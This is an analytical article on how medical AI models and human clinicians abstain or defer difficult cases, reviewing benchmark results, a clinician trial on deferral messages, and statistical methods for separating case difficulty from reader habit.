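GPT-4.1 was the most accurate model in the table and never abstained, even though it got about 40% of the altered questions wrong. None of the four GPT models abstained in any of the published runs. Because these models differ so much in ability and answered thousands of questions, the prompt or the way the researchers extracted answers may have contributed to the complete lack of abstentions. In the step-by-step results for GPT-4o on AMBOSS, three measures are identical to four decimal places for full and altered questions, which is almost certainly a copying error. The direct answers in the table above don't show this duplication.

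Machcha and colleagues also conclude that offering an abstention option increases a model's uncertainty more than removing a fact does. They measure uncertainty by the number of answers in a conformal prediction set. But the abstention option is an extra answer, so it can enlarge the set without the model becoming more uncertain. In the step-by-step runs, GPT-4o-mini's sets already included every answer, and adding the option increased their average size from 5.71 to 6.71.

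GPT-4.1 shows the opposite pattern when it answers AMBOSS questions directly. Its sets grew from 2.41 answers to 2.72 with the option and to 3.28 with the fact removed. The researchers recalibrated the sets for each version, so lower accuracy alone would have made them larger, even if the model's confidence had stayed the same. The larger sets therefore don't show that the model detected the missing fact and answered anyway.

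### Did the missing fact matter?

Removing a fact doesn't always make a question unanswerable. Human annotators checked 49 altered questions and judged that in 38 of them a clinician should abstain, ask for more information or order tests. Qwen models abstained in 5 of those 38 cases (13%) and in 2 of the other 11 (18%).

Machcha and colleagues report this as a precision of 71%, since 5 of the 7 abstentions were appropriate, and conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily. But abstention was appropriate on 78% of all 49 questions, so abstaining at random would have given a precision of 78% on average. Seven abstentions are too few to show that the models did worse than chance, but there is no sign that they did better.

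Abstaining on a multiple-choice question also differs from deferring in a clinic. The correct diagnosis is always among the options, so a model can reach it by ruling out the others. A radiologist looking at an unusual scan has no such list, and the real diagnosis may not have occurred to anyone. A model that abstains on an exam can't specify what further information it needs, whereas a pathologist can ask for another stain.

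### A missing ability or a suppressed one

Most medical exams for language models count only correct answers, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", which scores zero. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that such benchmarks reward guessing, and that penalizing errors would reward honest abstention instead.

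MedAbstain's basic prompt also pushes models to answer, because it states that only one option is correct and includes the instruction to "make your best effort and select the correct answer". A model that follows this instruction closely will avoid the abstention option even when its best guess is poor. The results therefore show how models behave under that prompt, and models might abstain more if the prompt explained the harm of a wrong answer.

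Training can change how often a model abstains. The Decoder reports that Meta nearly halved Muse Spark 1.1's rate of false statements because the model refused to answer more often. Refusing at random would also reduce false statements, but it wouldn't explain the model's lead on the handover index, which accounts for both how many cases a model answers and how reliable those answers are. Muse Spark 1.1 therefore probably has some ability to choose the right cases to refuse, and Meta found a way to make it use that ability more often.

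The format of the answer matters too. Tang and Chen's system, which gives each finding its own probability, was much better calibrated than a version of the same model that wrote its answers as text. Part of a model's apparent overconfidence may therefore come from the way researchers recover a probability from text. Tang and Chen caution that their system also had an extra trained component and more detailed training targets, so the format may not explain the whole difference. The text version was more accurate at counting blood cells.

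If models abstain poorly only because of how they are scored and prompted, they should abstain well once someone makes it clear that abstention can be correct. MedAbstain partly tests this. In some runs, it gave each model four worked examples before the question. For the altered questions, these came from a pool in which "abstain" was the correct answer in about a quarter of the examples.

With these examples, Qwen3-8B abstained on 29.1% of the altered AMBOSS questions, up from 10.6%. But it was right on 41.5% of the questions it answered, about the same as the 41.7% it got right when it had examples but no option to abstain. The examples made it abstain more often without making it better at choosing which questions to skip. Qwen2.5-14B, however, abstained on 28.0% of the questions and was right on 51.2% of the rest, compared with 44.0% without the option.

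Neither explanation fits both models. Qwen2.5-14B had some information about its likely errors, and the examples may have helped it use that information. Qwen3-8B showed no sign of such information in this test. Both models are small by current standards, so the results can't settle the question for the larger models in RadLE 2.0.

Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't reliably make it abstain more either. Qwen3-14B abstained on 23.7% of the full AMBOSS questions with its reasoning mode off and 13.1% with it on. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 42% to 49%, so some of the drop in abstention was justified. But abstention also fell on the altered questions, from 31.4% to 23.3%, even though more caution was appropriate there.

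The evidence favours treating a model's willingness to abstain and its judgement about when to abstain as separate problems. Scoring and prompts strongly affect how often a model abstains, so a low abstention rate doesn't show that it has no ability to recognise when it is likely to be wrong. But MedGemma's medical training and the worked examples given to Qwen3-8B changed how cautious the models were without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. RadLE 2.0 supports the narrower conclusion that many frontier models of July 2026 expressed too much confidence on difficult radiology cases, even when they could say "I don't know".

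A hospital can check whether a model's confidence predicts its errors by making it answer every case in a test set and recording its confidence in each answer. If the errors are concentrated among the low-confidence answers, the hospital can set its own confidence threshold for abstaining, even if the model rarely abstains on its own. If errors are equally common at every confidence level, a stricter prompt will turn the same share of right answers as wrong ones into abstentions.

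### Passing on a case with its reasoning

In 2025, Strong and colleagues proposed guided deferral, in which a model passes a report it is uncertain about to a clinician, along with its reasoning. The reasoning might point to a finding the clinician would otherwise overlook, or show that the model had misread a sentence.

A language model's suggestions can also mislead readers. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes two cases from a study in which five readers saw a model's suggestions. In one, the model correctly suggested mucormycosis, a fungal infection, with an excellent rationale. Three of the five readers had first chosen another diagnosis, and all five then chose the correct one. In the other, the model was wrong and four of the five accepted its suggestion.

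The risk that a model's reasoning will mislead a clinician is greatest in deferred cases, because a good deferral rule selects the cases in which the model is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the model's preferred diagnosis is wrong in 60 of 100 deferred cases, and a clinician working alone would be right 80% of the time, whether the model is right or wrong. Suppose also that the model's reasoning corrects three quarters of the clinician's errors when the model is right, but leads the clinician to abandon a quarter of their correct diagnoses when it is wrong. The clinician would gain 6 correct diagnoses and lose 12, ending with 74 instead of 80. If the model were right in 95 of the 100 cases, with the same effects on the clinician, the total would rise to about 93.

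A correct diagnosis may come with poor reasoning. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues asked their four models to explain why each option was right or wrong, and a fifth model compared the explanations with doctors' published comments. Depending on the model, 13% to 38% of the correct answers came with an unsound reason for rejecting at least one wrong option, though the fifth model may have made mistakes in grading. The models' confidence did not indicate which answers had these faults, so a clinician can't assume that a confident model has reasoned soundly.

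A service could reduce the risk by asking the clinician for a diagnosis before showing the model's reasoning. The safety net in the German screening study worked this way. If the service recorded both the first and the final diagnosis, it could also measure how often the reasoning corrected a mistake and how often it caused one.

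## A trial with 259 clinicians: what happens after the software abstains

When software defers a case, it can avoid misleading the clinician by showing only a message that it has abstained. Most simulations of deferral assume that the clinician then decides as they would without the software. CoDoC's simulated gains in breast screening depend on this assumption.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. After the software abstained, the clinicians diagnosed about as accurately as they had without it, but more of the patients who needed treatment went untreated.

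### How the trial worked

The clinicians completed an online survey of written cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways. A patient can have any combination of the three, so the clinicians made three diagnoses and three treatment decisions for each case: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to set the reference standard.

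Each clinician read nine cases, the first three without software. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see a score from 0 to 100 for every cause. The remaining 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some of the scores. Before starting, this group had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

The researchers built the abstention mechanism by hand, using the known diagnoses. Of the 135 predictions for the 45 patients, they withheld 28, of which about 10% were correct. The other 107 were 91% accurate, so about ten wrong predictions must still have been displayed. However, the researchers also describe the mechanism as withholding every incorrect prediction.

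### What changed after abstention

The table gives the results for the 28 mostly wrong predictions. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between clinicians and patients.

| Measure | No software | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses, among patients with the condition | 39% | 44% | 46% |
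| False diagnoses, among patients without it | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments, among patients without it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Showing clinicians the wrong predictions clearly reduced their accuracy. Withholding those predictions restored diagnostic accuracy, the prespecified main outcome, to within a point of its starting level. Treatment accuracy recovered less than half of what it had lost, though the remaining gap of 7 points is not statistically significant.

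The rise in missed treatments, from 31% to 42%, is statistically significant, but the rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, is not. The two increases are similar in size and both are uncertain, so this difference doesn't show that abstention affects treatment but not diagnosis. If the treatment figures are right, 11 more of every 100 patients who needed a treatment would go without it. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreating respiratory failure may do more harm than overtreating it.

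When the software abstained, missed diagnoses rose by 7 points and false ones fell by 7, so clinicians seem to have wanted more evidence before diagnosing a condition. Requiring more evidence can't fully explain the change in their treatment decisions, because they missed more needed treatments without giving fewer unneeded ones.

Everyone read the unaided cases first, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the survey could have contributed to the rise in missed treatments when clinicians used the software. Only the comparison between the two groups that used the software was randomized, and their rates of missed treatment were almost identical (41% and 42%). Withholding wrong predictions helped by reducing unneeded treatments. A third group that read all nine cases unaided would have shown how much of the rise in missed treatments was due to the order of the cases.

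Judging abstention also requires looking at the 107 predictions that remained on display. For these, treatment accuracy was 76% without software, 81% when clinicians saw every prediction and 83% when the software withheld the bad ones. Weighting the two sets of predictions by size gives a rough overall accuracy of 73% without software, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with the bad ones withheld. So the software with abstention probably still did more good than harm, at least by a measure that counts a missed treatment and an unneeded one equally.

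### Differences between clinicians

Jabbour and colleagues also split the results by training and previous use of AI in clinical practice. Advanced practice practitioners are nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter training than physicians. Because the groups were too small, the researchers treated these comparisons as exploratory and did not test them for significance.

| Group | Correct treatment decisions: no software, shown, withheld | Missed treatments: no software, shown, withheld |
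|---|---|---|
| 66 advanced practice practitioners | 66%, 48%, 61% | 31%, 43%, 41% |
| 191 physicians | 62%, 52%, 54% | 32%, 40%, 43% |
| 78 clinicians who had used AI | 61%, 52%, 61% | 35%, 38%, 37% |
| 181 clinicians who had not | 64%, 52%, 55% | 30%, 43%, 43% |

Seeing wrong predictions lowered the practitioners' accuracy more than the physicians', and the practitioners also regained more accuracy when the software withheld those predictions. Missed treatments rose by about 10 points in both groups.

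Missed treatments rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used AI before and by 13 among the others. The difference was much smaller for missed diagnoses, which rose by 5 points and 8 points respectively. The experienced group was also older and included more men and more physicians, so experience with AI may not be what mattered. It would be unwise to exempt a clinician from training based on this comparison.

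### Why the message might change decisions

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the deferral to mean "no disease", even though they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't. They also suggest availability bias, the tendency to think something likelier because it comes to mind easily. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia may settle on heart failure and stop looking. A trial could separate the two explanations by withholding all three scores. If clinicians still missed more treatments, displayed scores could not be the cause.

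The message may also have made cases seem harder. On a scale from 1 to 4, average perceived difficulty was 1.17 without software, 1.20 with every prediction shown and 1.27 after abstention. Any extra thought took little time, since the median clinician finished the survey in 20 minutes with abstention and 19 without it.

In an earlier experiment, telling people that the software had deferred improved their accuracy. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 members of the public whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The software had deferred all 80 photographs, but the participants learned this for only half of them. They were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the software had deferred. Bondi and colleagues think people may have concentrated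 harder because they expected a difficult image.

Adding the software's guess to that message removed most of the gain and lowered accuracy to about 59%. The guess lowered accuracy most when it was wrong and came without a warning. People were then right 41.9% of the time, compared with about 51% on the same photographs under the other conditions. Photographs that were difficult for the software tended to be difficult for people too, so a wrong guess often reached someone who was already unsure.

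The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their results. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, people answered one question about each photograph, so there were no other predictions to distract them. Each person also saw every type of message in mixed order, which avoids the problem of the unaided cases coming first. But the researchers measured overall accuracy, which can rise even when people miss more animals, if they also report fewer animals that aren't there.

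More recent software for mammograms sorts its predictions into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain zone, where it explicitly advises radiologists to rely on their own assessment. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports an average sensitivity of 95% with this system, 73.3% with ordinary AI and 61.7% without AI. These figures combine all three zones, so they don't show what radiologists did after the software abstained. The reported predictive values also imply that about half the test mammograms showed cancer, far more than in real screening, and radiologists may behave differently when cancer is rare.

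### Which readers use AI advice well

A hospital would struggle to limit the software to readers who handle it well, because they are hard to identify in advance. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) compared 140 radiologists' readings of chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. Some radiologists improved with the predictions and others got worse. Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would improve.

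The accuracy of the prediction mattered more. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference standard, the radiologists' own error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 17 points.

Yu and colleagues also show how easily a study can wrongly conclude that AI helps weak readers most. A radiologist who has bad luck on the unaided cases will usually do better on a second reading, with or without AI. The link between weak unaided performance and improvement was strong when the researchers measured both on the same cases, but it was no longer significant when they used separate cases for each.

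Expertise seems to help readers resist bad advice. The mucormycosis example in the previous section comes from a study that *Radiology* published in August 2026, with ten readers and 100 chest cases. According to AuntMinnie, one language model was right on 76% of the cases and the other on 27%. More expert readers were less likely to accept a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54), but readers were more likely to accept one when its rationale was better written (odds ratio 1.71). If a reader would otherwise accept 40% of wrong suggestions, greater expertise would lower that rate to about 26%, while a better-written rationale would raise it to about 53%.

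The same study found that readers and models worked together more successfully when the model expressed high confidence (odds ratio 3.82), though this mattered less for experts. That is useful only if the model is usually right when it is confident, and in the RadLE tests many leading models gave wrong answers with high confidence.

Resisting advice leads to errors when the advice is good. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, professors who disagreed with the AI accepted its answer in 66% of cases, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. When the professors rejected its answer, their final diagnosis was right only 42% of the time. This may be why expertise can protect readers from wrong advice but did not predict who gained overall in the study by Yu and colleagues.

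Experts also have less room to improve. *The Expertise Paradox*, a study of brain scans, measured how often a reader's top three diagnoses included the correct one. Help from a language model raised that share by about 19 percentage points for neurology and neurosurgery residents, and by 4 points for neuroradiologists, who were already at 83%.

Abstention may affect how willing experts are to accept an AI's advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people a series of financial decisions. For some participants, the AI occasionally answered "No advice available". Everyone then received advice on two final decisions. Among people who considered themselves experts, those who had seen the AI abstain switched to its recommendation 53% of the time, compared with 38% for those who had always received advice. Among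 the rest, acceptance was 68% with abstention and 73% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

The abstentions were random and the advice was equally sound in both groups, so better advice can't explain the difference. The difference may not carry over to medicine, and self-rated expertise is not the same as skill. Still, a deferral message could influence the cases the software answers as well as those it passes on.

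### Wording the message and testing the team

The phrase "the model defers to you" leaves out that pneumonia is still possible. A clearer message would be "The software has not assessed pneumonia. The patient may or may not have it." The hospital could also state how often past patients had pneumonia when the software abstained, to discourage clinicians from reading an abstention as "no disease." That figure could sway clinicians too much, so the hospital should compare the wordings in a trial before choosing one.

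If the displayed scores draw attention away from the missing one, the software could ask for the clinician's opinion on all three conditions before showing any scores. The results from the Serengeti photographs are a reason to leave the software's own guess out of the deferral message.

In the learning-to-defer rule, *p* should be the accuracy of a reader who knows that the software has abstained. Suppose the software is right on 58% of a group of cases and deferral has no other drawback. If clinicians working alone are right on 62% of them, a simulation would defer the whole group. But if their accuracy falls to 55% after an abstention message, as treatment accuracy did in the trial, the software should keep those cases.

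To measure that accuracy, a hospital would have to randomly assign comparable cases to clinicians with no software and clinicians who see the abstention message, and shuffle the order. Detecting a rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% would take about 300 decisions in each group about patients who need the treatment, and more because each clinician would make several of those decisions. The hospital should test the real abstention mechanism, which won't have access to the correct diagnoses and will leave more wrong predictions on display than the hand-built one did. It should repeat the test after a few months of use, since clinicians may learn what a deferral means or start to ignore it.

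## Separating case difficulty from reader habit and specialty

A reader who defers 20% of cases may have received harder cases than their colleagues did, may tolerate less doubt, or may be working outside their specialty. To compare its readers or train an AI reviewer on their decisions, a hospital has to distinguish these causes, but it can't do so from most deferral records.

### A three-part model

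The odds of deferral are the chance that a reader defers a case divided by the chance that they don't. Odds of 0.25 mean one deferral for every four answers, or a deferral rate of 20%. A simple model multiplies three numbers:

odds of deferral = difficulty × caution × match

Difficulty depends on the case, and caution depends on the reader. A more cautious reader has a lower deferral threshold, so they pass cases on at a lower level of uncertainty. Match is 1 when the case is outside the reader's specialty, and below 1 inside it if expertise makes deferral less likely. Taking logarithms turns the product of difficulty, caution and match into a sum, which can be fitted with logistic regression.

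Suppose a pathologist defers one case in six, which is odds of 0.2. A difficulty of 0.1 and a caution of 2 would produce that rate, but so would a difficulty of 0.2 and a caution of 1. If nobody else reads these cases, even a million of them would give the deferral rate almost exactly without showing which pair of values is right.

Specialty also makes it harder to separate case difficulty from reader habit. In the invented example below, kidney cases are twice as difficult as skin cases, the kidney specialist is twice as cautious as the skin specialist, and each specialist's odds of deferring are halved on cases in their own specialty.

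| Reader | Skin cases (difficulty 0.1) | Kidney cases (difficulty 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Skin specialist (caution 1) | odds 0.05, or 4.8% deferred | odds 0.2, or 16.7% deferred |
| Kidney specialist (caution 2) | odds 0.2, or 16.7% deferred | odds 0.2, or 16.7% deferred |

Neither specialist's record alone is enough to work out the effect of specialty, because the two fields also differ in difficulty. Someone who saw only the skin specialist's record would wrongly conclude that specialty cuts the odds to a quarter, and someone who saw only the kidney specialist's would wrongly conclude that it makes no difference.

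Combining the two records gives the correct match factor. The skin specialist's odds for skin cases are 0.25 times their odds for kidney cases, and for the kidney specialist the ratio is 1. Dividing 0.25 by 1 cancels difficulty and caution and leaves the match factor squared, because each specialist contributes it once. The match factor is therefore the square root of 0.25, which is 0.5. This works only if the two readers get equally difficult cases of each type and specialty helps them equally.

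The recalculated Arizona comparison found little effect of specialty. It compared each reader's specialty cases with the same reader's other cases, which controlled for how cautious each reader was but not for differences in difficulty between fields.

### Shared cases, random assignment and case mix

The most direct way to separate case difficulty from reader habit is to give several readers the same cases. Suppose two pathologists read the same 200 slides without conferring, and one defers 40 while the other defers 10. Case difficulty can't explain the difference. If both rank the slides from least to most doubtful in the same order and differ only in caution, all 10 slides should be among the 40. If only 2 are, about as many as chance would produce, the pathologists disagree about which slides are doubtful.

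*Interpretation of Thoracic Radiography Shows Large Discrepancies* compared how board-certified radiologists, radiology residents and residents from other departments read the same chest X-rays. The readers rated findings from 0 to 4, with the middle of the scale for uncertainty. When they suspected pneumonia, all three groups most often chose the middle rating, which suggests that the images were hard to judge. But both groups of residents suspected pneumonia in the right lung more often than the board-certified radiologists did, and that difference must come from the readers.

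Shared cases can also give a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the readers being compared. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* divided 20 radiology cases into basic and complex halves by how often a control group without help from a model diagnosed them correctly. A service could similarly rate each case by how many other readers passed it on.

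Duplicate reading is expensive, and a small number of duplicate reads isn't enough to separate case difficulty from reader habit. Two pathologists initially viewed 42 of the Arizona cases, but at a deferral rate of 9%, each would have deferred only about four.

Random assignment needs only one reader per case. If a computer assigns cases at random, each reader's cases will be about equally difficult on average, so a large difference in deferral rates must come from the readers. Random assignment can't show how difficult any single case was, or whether two readers would have deferred the same cases.

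Without random assignment, readers may choose their own cases. *Association of Clinical Characteristics With Variation in Emergency Physician Preferences for Patients* found that some emergency physicians tended to pick older patients with more illnesses, while others avoided them. Physicians also picked younger and healthier patients as their shifts went on. The differences between physicians disappeared at night, when the only physician on duty had to see everyone. Adjusting for these preferences moved 75% of the physicians in the highest-charging fifth to a lower group. Picking slides from a shared worklist could distort readers' deferral rates in the same way, and night shifts with one reader would be a good test of this.

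The remaining option is to adjust for case mix. Suppose one reader gets 80 easy cases and 20 hard ones, and another gets 20 easy cases and 80 hard ones. Both defer 5% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones, so their overall rates are 8% and 17%. Comparing them separately on easy and hard cases removes the difference. But adjustment works only for recorded features, and a pathologist may defer a slide because of an unrecorded one.

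It also matters who recorded the variables used to adjust for case difficulty. *Medicalising diagnoses and treatment preferences*, a study of throat complaints in primary care, found that clinicians who prescribed antibiotics readily tended to choose diagnoses that justified them. Adjusting prescribing rates for the diagnosis therefore hides some of the variation between clinicians. In pathology, a cautious reader may write "atypical" on many slides and then defer them, and adjusting for that label would make the reader look average. The organ, the type of specimen and the referring hospital's diagnosis are safer choices because the reader didn't supply them.

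### Reading deferral and error rates together

A fair comparison of deferral rates shows which readers defer more. Judging whether they are right to do so also requires the error rate on the cases each reader kept. Suppose three readers each get 1,000 randomly assigned cases.

| Reader | Deferred | Errors among kept cases |
|---|---|---|
| X | 200 (20%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Y | 50 (5%) | 19 of 950 (2%) |
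| Z | 50 (5%) | 57 of 950 (6%) |

Y is more skilled than X. If Y deferred another 150 cases at random, those cases would include about 3 of Y's 19 errors, leaving 16 errors in 800 cases, the same as X. Y could presumably choose which cases to defer better than at random, and would then make fewer errors than X at the same deferral rate.

X may be weak at diagnosis or at judging which cases are doubtful. Suppose Y would have misdiagnosed 15 of the 50 cases it deferred, and X would have misdiagnosed 18 of its 200. Each would make 34 errors if forced to answer every case, so X diagnoses as well as Y but defers many cases unnecessarily. If X would instead have misdiagnosed 60 of the 200, X is a weaker diagnostician who judges well when to ask for help. Only provisional diagnoses on the deferred cases can show which weakness X has.

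Y and Z have the same deferral rate, but Y defers few cases because Y can handle most of them, while Z keeps cases that Z gets wrong. A manager who looked only at deferral rates would question X and leave Z alone. If Z had doubts about most of the 57 errors, a lower threshold for deferring would help. If Z felt certain about them, Z needs training or a second reader, because Z would have had no reason to defer.

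These differences are hard to see in small caseloads. The next table gives each reader 50 cases, with counts as close to the same rates as whole numbers allow.

| Reader | Deferred, with 95% confidence interval | Errors among kept cases, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 of 50 (10% to 34%) | 1 of 40 (0.1% to 13%) |
| Y | 3 of 50 (1% to 17%) | 1 of 47 (0.1% to 11%) |
| Z | 3 of 50 (1% to 17%) | 3 of 47 (1% to 18%) |

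Y and Z now differ by two errors, which could easily be luck. A service would need about 375 kept cases from each reader to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 2% and 6%. It would need only about 75 cases from each to have the same chance of detecting the difference between deferral rates of 20% and 5%. A service will therefore notice X's high deferral rate long before it can tell whether Z is unsafe.

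### Skill and preference among radiologists

In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) used this kind of paired reading to study diagnosis, rather than deferral, in 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Which radiologist read an X-ray depended largely on when the patient arrived and who was available, so assignment was close to random among patients at the same place and time.

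For each radiologist, they calculated a diagnosis rate, the share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia, and a miss rate, the share who left without that diagnosis but received it on returning within ten days. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a missed case from 0.2% to 1.8%.

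Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also had higher miss rates. Differences in threshold alone can't produce this pattern, because if radiologists were equally skilled, those who diagnosed pneumonia more often would miss less of it. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck and colleagues, 2016), an earlier study of doctors' use of imaging, separated patients' likely benefit from doctors' tendency to order tests, but assumed that the doctors were equally skilled.

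The two rates can rank only some pairs of radiologists. A radiologist who diagnoses more pneumonia than a colleague and also misses more must be less skilled. A radiologist who diagnoses the same amount or less must also be less skilled if the extra misses outnumber the difference in diagnoses. Among the invented readers above, Z is clearly worse than Y, but X made 16 errors in all and Y made 19, so ranking Y above X required assuming that Y would choose extra deferrals at least as well as chance.

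To measure each radiologist's skill, the researchers fitted a model in which radiologists receive an imperfect signal of how likely pneumonia is and diagnose it when the signal passes a personal threshold. The signal's correlation with the patient's true condition averaged 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 0.93 at the 90th. The average radiologist behaved as if a missed case were 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, and this ratio ranged from 5.6 at the 10th percentile to 7.9 at the 90th. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes.

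A less skilled radiologist who fears missing pneumonia has good reason to diagnose it more often, because more X-rays look doubtful to them. Chan and colleagues found that making all radiologists diagnose at the same rate could therefore do harm, whereas improving their skill could bring much larger gains. A uniform deferral rate would carry the same risk. If X would have misdiagnosed 60 of the 200 deferred cases, with the errors spread evenly, telling X to defer only 50 of them would add 45 wrong diagnoses.

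These estimates assume that patients were assigned to radiologists effectively at random, but the researchers found small imbalances in patients' characteristics between radiologists with high and low diagnosis rates. In a subset of hospitals where patients' ages were well balanced, the imbalances were negligible and the main results held. The model also assumes that untreated pneumonia eventually becomes obvious. Some patients may have gone to a hospital outside the system, and others may have caught pneumonia after the X-ray, though random assignment should spread such cases evenly across radiologists.

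Even with these assumptions, the researchers couldn't observe false positives directly, since antibiotics often make it impossible to tell whether a treated patient had pneumonia. Deferral leaves a similar gap, because we don't see the errors the reader would have made on the deferred cases. The comparison is limited because, unlike whether a patient has pneumonia, whether a case would be misdiagnosed depends on the reader. A miss rate for deferral therefore combines skill at diagnosis with skill at recognizing doubt.

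### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

When software decides which cases to defer, a hospital can ask how much each deferral improved accuracy. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) distinguish two situations.

In the easier situation, the hospital can see what the software would have answered on the cases it deferred, and compares the reader's accuracy on those cases with the software's. The researchers did this for software that looked for cloudy areas of lung on chest X-rays. For each image, they chose one of several experts' readings at random. With the threshold set to keep about 80% of images, the reader was right 21 percentage points more often than the software on the deferred ones. Accuracy across all images rose by less than 4 points, from 83.2% to 87.0%, because the software deferred fewer than a fifth of them.

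The gain was 26 points for men and about 15 for women, and only the men's gain was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Judging from the published p-values, a gap this large between the two groups would arise by chance about one time in ten, so Palomba and colleagues go too far in concluding that deferral benefited men but not women.

In the harder situation, the software's answers are missing for deferred cases. The hospital can still use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a threshold with cases just below it. Suppose the software defers every scan with a deferral score above 0.70. A scan that scores 0.71 is hardly different from one that scores 0.69, but a reader diagnoses the first and the software diagnoses the second. If readers are right on 88% of scans just above the threshold and the software is right on 80% of those just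 below, deferring raises accuracy by about 8 percentage points for scans near 0.70.

The main assumption is that neither the reader's accuracy nor the software's would jump at that score for some other reason. Nobody can confirm this directly, but three checks can cast doubt on it:

- The number of cases should not change abruptly at the threshold, as it might if staff could nudge scores to one side.
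- Features fixed beforehand, such as the patient's age, should be similar on both sides.
- Repeating the analysis at a false threshold, where nothing changes, should show no effect.

The estimate applies only to cases near the threshold, but it can help a hospital decide whether to move the threshold. A gain large enough to justify a deferral is a reason to defer a little more, in keeping with the best deferral rule, while a loss is a reason to defer less. If two hospitals have similar readers and use the same software at different thresholds, researchers can also make an estimate for the scores in between, given further assumptions.

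The method needs a lot of data. For the most accurate chest X-ray system, none of the estimates at nine thresholds was statistically significant after correction. The test set had only about 900 images, and those far from a threshold contribute little to its estimate. The false thresholds showed no effect, which is reassuring, but the first check failed at several real thresholds because the scores were bunched together. On a dataset of offensive messages, one system showed a clear result, with people about 35 points more accurate than the software at a threshold that kept 90% of messages.

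The framework also assumes that the result for one case doesn't depend on which other cases the software deferred. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Too Much of the Same*. They had 226 people each classify 150 galaxy photographs as smooth or not smooth, and varied the mix of the two types. People who saw mostly one type were less accurate on that type than people who saw a more even mix. The researchers suggest that a long run of the same answer made participants suspicious, so they changed answers that had been right.

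Deferral can easily create such a lopsided mix. Pesenti and colleagues tested three deferral methods on a chest X-ray dataset in which about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. The methods aimed to defer 10% of images but passed on between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. Moving a threshold could therefore change how well readers do on cases that were already reaching them. The mix of cases may affect radiologists less than volunteers sorting galaxies, but a hospital that moves its threshold should measure its readers' accuracy again.

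Pathologists don't usually record a score when they defer a case, so this design can't be applied to most telepathology records. A service could collect the data by asking readers for a probability with each provisional diagnosis and requiring them to pass on any case below a set threshold. It would then have to check whether readers were adjusting their probabilities to keep or pass on cases as they preferred.

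### What an AI reviewer learns from human deferrals

A developer with thousands of past deferrals might train software to predict them. The software would learn the habits of the readers who supplied the data, including how often they deferred each kind of case. If Arizona's Readers A and D had kept their own deferral rates but swapped caseloads, the overall rate would have been about 12% instead of 9%. Software trained on those records would have deferred about a third more often because of a change in the duty rota.

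The software would also learn to defer for reasons unrelated to doubt. If a local rule requires glass slides for bone marrow, the software will defer bone marrow cases even at a hospital without that rule.

*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes software outside medicine that learned deferral as a label. It reads a text and answers "yes", "no" or "TBD", where "TBD" means that the decision should wait. It matched the labels on 82.6% of 44,597 test items, but this doesn't show that a "yes" or "no" would have been wrong on the items marked "TBD".

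Training software on whether readers' answers were right separates their accuracy from their tendency to defer. Suppose a cautious reader defers 40% of borderline moles and a bold one defers 10%, but both would be right on 90% of them if they had to answer. Software trained on equal numbers of each reader's decisions to defer or answer would defer 25%, which matches neither reader's rate and is unrelated to their accuracy. Software trained on their answers and the biopsy results, as in learning to defer, would learn that both are right on 90% of such moles.

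Palomba and colleagues tested a method called Compare Confidence, which trains separate models for the diagnosis and for the reader's accuracy. When the software kept about 80% of chest X-rays, the method was 89.9% accurate, against 89.1% for a method that considered only the software's own uncertainty, a difference of about seven images. Modeling the reader may have helped so little because the "reader" was a random choice among several experts, with no consistent strengths to learn.

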